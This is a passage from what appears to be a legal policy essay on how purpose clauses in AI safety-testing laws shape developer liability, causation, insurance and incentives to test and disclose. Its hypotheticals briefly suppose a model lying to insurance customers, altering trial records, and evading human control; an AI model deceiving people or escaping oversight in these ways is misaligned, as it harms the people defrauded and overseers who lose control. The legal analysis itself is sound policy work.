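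A developer might also deliberately release a model with no safeguards, knowing that it would answer any question about weapons. Its answers would then be intended, so the third clause would absurdly exclude victims of a weapon. A legislature that uses this clause should therefore combine it with the closed list. If the clause also required that the user did not intend the behaviour, it would leave another gap, because an attacker does intend the harm.

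The two duties do not need the same clause, because the two exercises are supposed to find different things. The clause for a weapons evaluation could have a closed list of harms, while the clause for open-ended red-teaming could also cover unintended behaviour. The insurance customers' harm would then not be covered, because the developer in their case skipped only a weapons test. The harm to patients in the falsified trial would be covered, because the developer in their case skipped red-teaming. But if one evaluation would expose several dangers, Porat's arithmetic is a reason to give it the wider clause.

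### Requiring a connection with the risk

A broad clause needs a limit so that victims can't rely on breaches that made no difference. A drafter could add: "A person may rely on a breach only if compliance would have made the harm less likely, other than by delaying the model's release." This is a statutory version of Porat's increased-risk test. The words about delay exclude cases where the breach mattered only because of timing, like that of the speeding trolley hit by a falling tree.

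For example, a victim could not rely on the fact that a developer filed its red-teaming report two days late. Under this limit, whether the customers in the fraud case can rely on the absence of the weapons test depends on what the test would have covered. They can if it would have included conversations in which the model might lie, but not if it would have consisted only of chemistry questions.

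The drafter should also decide whether this limit replaces proof of factual cause or adds to it. In the earlier example, there was a 42% chance that running the skipped test would have prevented the harm. That shows compliance would have made the harm less likely, but not that it would probably have prevented it. If the limit replaced the but-for test, developers would often pay in full for harms that compliance would probably not have prevented, so it would be safer to add the limit to that test.

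Even so, some American courts would be more generous to the victim. Ramakrishnan discusses *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which Judge Guido Calabresi ruled that if an act is wrongful because it makes a particular type of accident more likely, and that type of accident then happens, a jury may find that the act caused it. A purpose clause could therefore also help a victim prove causation, because a court might use it to decide which types of accident made the breach wrongful.

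### Unfair surprise, open-ended exposure and insurance

A developer that knew which test it had to run has only a weak argument that it is unfair to make it pay for a type of harm nobody had named. A written clause also gives it better warning than a purpose that a judge infers after the accident.

The U.S. Supreme Court gives an example of the danger of vague wording in *Fischer*. A sentencing law listed burglary, arson, extortion and the use of explosives, and then any crime that "otherwise" created a serious risk of injury. The court first held that drunk driving was too unlike the listed crimes to count, and later struck down the "otherwise" category as too vague. Courts are usually stricter about vagueness in criminal law, but a drafter can reduce the danger in any law by defining the required conduct precisely, even if the purpose is broad.

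A developer's liability could also be very large. If a model cheated 200,000 people out of $500 each, the losses would total $100 million, and some victims might be hard to distinguish from people who had made a bad purchase. A legislature can cap compensation for financial loss, or treat a breach in such cases only as evidence of carelessness. For deaths and injuries, it could still presume carelessness from a breach unless the developer proves that it took reasonable care to comply. These limits are more precise than a narrow purpose clause, which could also exclude people with severe injuries.

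Insurance is a harder problem because insurers need to estimate how often they will pay and how much, and they have little data on unintended model behaviour. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* describes insurers moving away from AI coverage, but compares this to the 2010s, when insurers were nervous about covering cyberattacks. Security measures such as multi-factor authentication became standard as a result. A post on the Institute for Law & AI's website names several start-ups that provide AI cover or help other insurers to price it. Its author works for one of them, so the post's optimism deserves some caution.

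Geistfeld describes another cost in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*. According to the abstract on LexBlog, a company's liability insurance often pays for injuries that the victim's own health insurance already covers. Customers then pay for both policies, because companies pass the cost of liability on through their prices. He is criticising strict liability, which would increase claims much more than a purpose clause that helps victims prove carelessness. The argument is also weaker for losses that people rarely insure against. For example, the customers in the fraud case are unlikely to have separate insurance against being lied to about the policy they bought.

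### Whether liability discourages testing

Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose the risks of their models. Testing can produce evidence that a product is dangerous, which helps victims prove causation, and evidence that the company knew, which can lead to punitive damages. Makers of toxic substances have the same reason to avoid testing, but regulators often force them to test.

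He thinks the problem is especially serious for AI because developers have most of the expertise and information, and society relies on them to discover the risks. Some of the worst risks, such as a model evading human control, are still poorly understood. Liability might therefore leave governments with less of the information they need most.

This is a strong objection to relying on liability alone, but it is weaker against a broad purpose for a duty to test. A developer breaks such a duty by failing to look, so liability for the breach makes ignorance more expensive. Suppose a test and any necessary repairs would cost $3 million on average and prevent the harm from a particular fault. There is a 10% chance that the model has the fault, which would do $100 million of harm. (These figures are invented.)

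| Purpose of the duty | Chance that victims prove carelessness | Expected bill for skipping the test | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, so victims have no presumption | 20% | 0.10 × 0.20 × $100 million = $2 million | Skip the test |
| Broad, so victims have a presumption | 60% | 0.10 × 0.60 × $100 million = $6 million | Run the test |

Test records can help a developer too. In *Raine*, one of the lawsuits over a teenager's suicide, the family alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. In its answer to the complaint, OpenAI cited its testing, including tests related to users' mental health, as evidence that it had been careful, which would have been harder to do without records.

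The objection is more persuasive for tests and disclosures that no law requires. A developer might run the required test, notice something strange about the model and decide not to investigate. It might also describe an incident as vaguely as possible, because a victim's lawyer could obtain the report.

A legislature could reduce the second problem by barring victims from using incident reports as evidence, while letting them prove the same facts in other ways. American law already treats the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports this way. The legislature would still have to punish developers that failed to report, because this protection alone gives them little reason to disclose incidents.

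Ramakrishnan suggests stronger measures. A developer that wrongfully injures someone could owe extra damages if it did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident. It could face similar penalties if it had not employed competent independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for not employing such evaluators, or for omitting a precaution that a comparable developer used. He doubts that even these measures would be enough, and wants government officials or independent experts to have the power to check developers' work before anyone is hurt.

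Another supporter of liability concedes, in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, that liability does little to encourage research that benefits everyone. A developer that discovers a better way to align models may make its rivals' models safer too, but it avoids paying damages only for the harm its own models would have caused. Making the purpose clause broader or narrower would not change this.

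### The case for a narrow clause

The most practical reason for a legislature to choose a closed list is that a broad clause might keep the law from passing. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) contrasts SB 53 with the vetoed SB 1047, which focused more on making companies liable for harm. If adding broad liability to SB 53 had led to another veto, California would have had no safety frameworks or incident reports, and the people a broad clause was supposed to help would have been less safe.

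Narrow liability also makes it easier for developers to put precise promises in their frameworks. If a developer expects that breaking any promise could lead to claims over any kind of harm, it will make fewer promises, and its lawyers will replace "we will run this test for 200 hours" with "we will test appropriately". The developer risks less by being specific if the promise supports only claims about weapons.

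A broad clause could even distract developers from catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, so the expected harm is $1 billion. If the developer has only $50 billion, it expects to pay at most $50 million for the catastrophe. Suppose the model is also likely to cause $200 million of ordinary losses, which the company would have to pay in full. The company then saves more by having its testers look for the ordinary losses, even though the expected harm from the catastrophe is five times greater. A narrow duty, backed by a regulator, keeps some of the testers working on the catastrophe.

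Some supporters of safety rules would offer developers even more protection. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes letting them volunteer for oversight by private bodies that the government authorises and supervises. Developers that met a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of models. The public would give up some claims in return for inspections before anyone was hurt. Since the protection covers misuse, victims of misalignment should still be able to sue.

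Finally, people not covered by a narrow purpose clause can still sue for ordinary negligence. The legislature has only denied them a shortcut, and it may be right to do so for dangers it has not studied.

Supporters of a broad clause can answer that nobody can list every harm from misalignment in advance, so a closed list leaves out people harmed in ways nobody predicted. Developers know far more about their models than victims do, and they decide whether to run the tests. An ordinary negligence claim is a poor substitute if the victim cannot afford an expert or obtain the evidence. A closed list also goes out of date as models gain new abilities, and a legislature may take years to add to it.

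The best answer to the argument about distraction is to require the catastrophe tests separately and fine developers that skip them. The argument about promises is harder to answer while developers write their own duties, but it is much weaker if the law specifies a minimum test. A broad purpose is therefore easier to justify for a clear, compulsory duty to search for unexpected behaviour than for a company's vague, voluntary promise.

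### What standards bodies and companies can do

A voluntary standard can be more useful as evidence of reasonable care if it explains the aim of each test. A standard for red-teaming might state: "Testers should look for any behaviour that could seriously injure people, including behaviour that this standard does not mention." A voluntary standard should also separate minimum requirements from suggestions, so that a developer is not blamed for omitting something optional.

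Drafters should be cautious about stating that the standard is not intended to affect liability. This disclaimer may reassure companies enough to adopt the standard, but a judge could still decide that the document shows what careful developers do. A clear account of the evidence behind each precaution would help the judge more than the disclaimer.

*Topore*, the case about the railroad's printed rule, gives companies a reason to describe their tests narrowly, but a broad description can also help them. A developer that promises to look for any dangerous behaviour, says how long it will look and records the search has good evidence of care if the search misses something. It should promise only to search, because nobody can guarantee to find every fault.

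A large customer can insist on a broader promise. A hospital could require in its contract that the developer's tests cover anything that might injure patients, including altered records and equipment that stops working. Even if patients could not enforce the contract themselves, they could then use it as evidence that the developer knew about these dangers.

To protect the public, a legislature can stop developers from narrowing the purpose through the wording of their own safety frameworks. It could add: "The purposes in this Act apply to every commitment in a safety framework, however the developer describes them." In California, this would help the insurance customers answer the objection that the developer's promise was only about weapons, though they would still need the Act's purposes to cover fraud. Developers might respond by promising less, so the legislature would also have to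 set minimum commitments that every framework must include.
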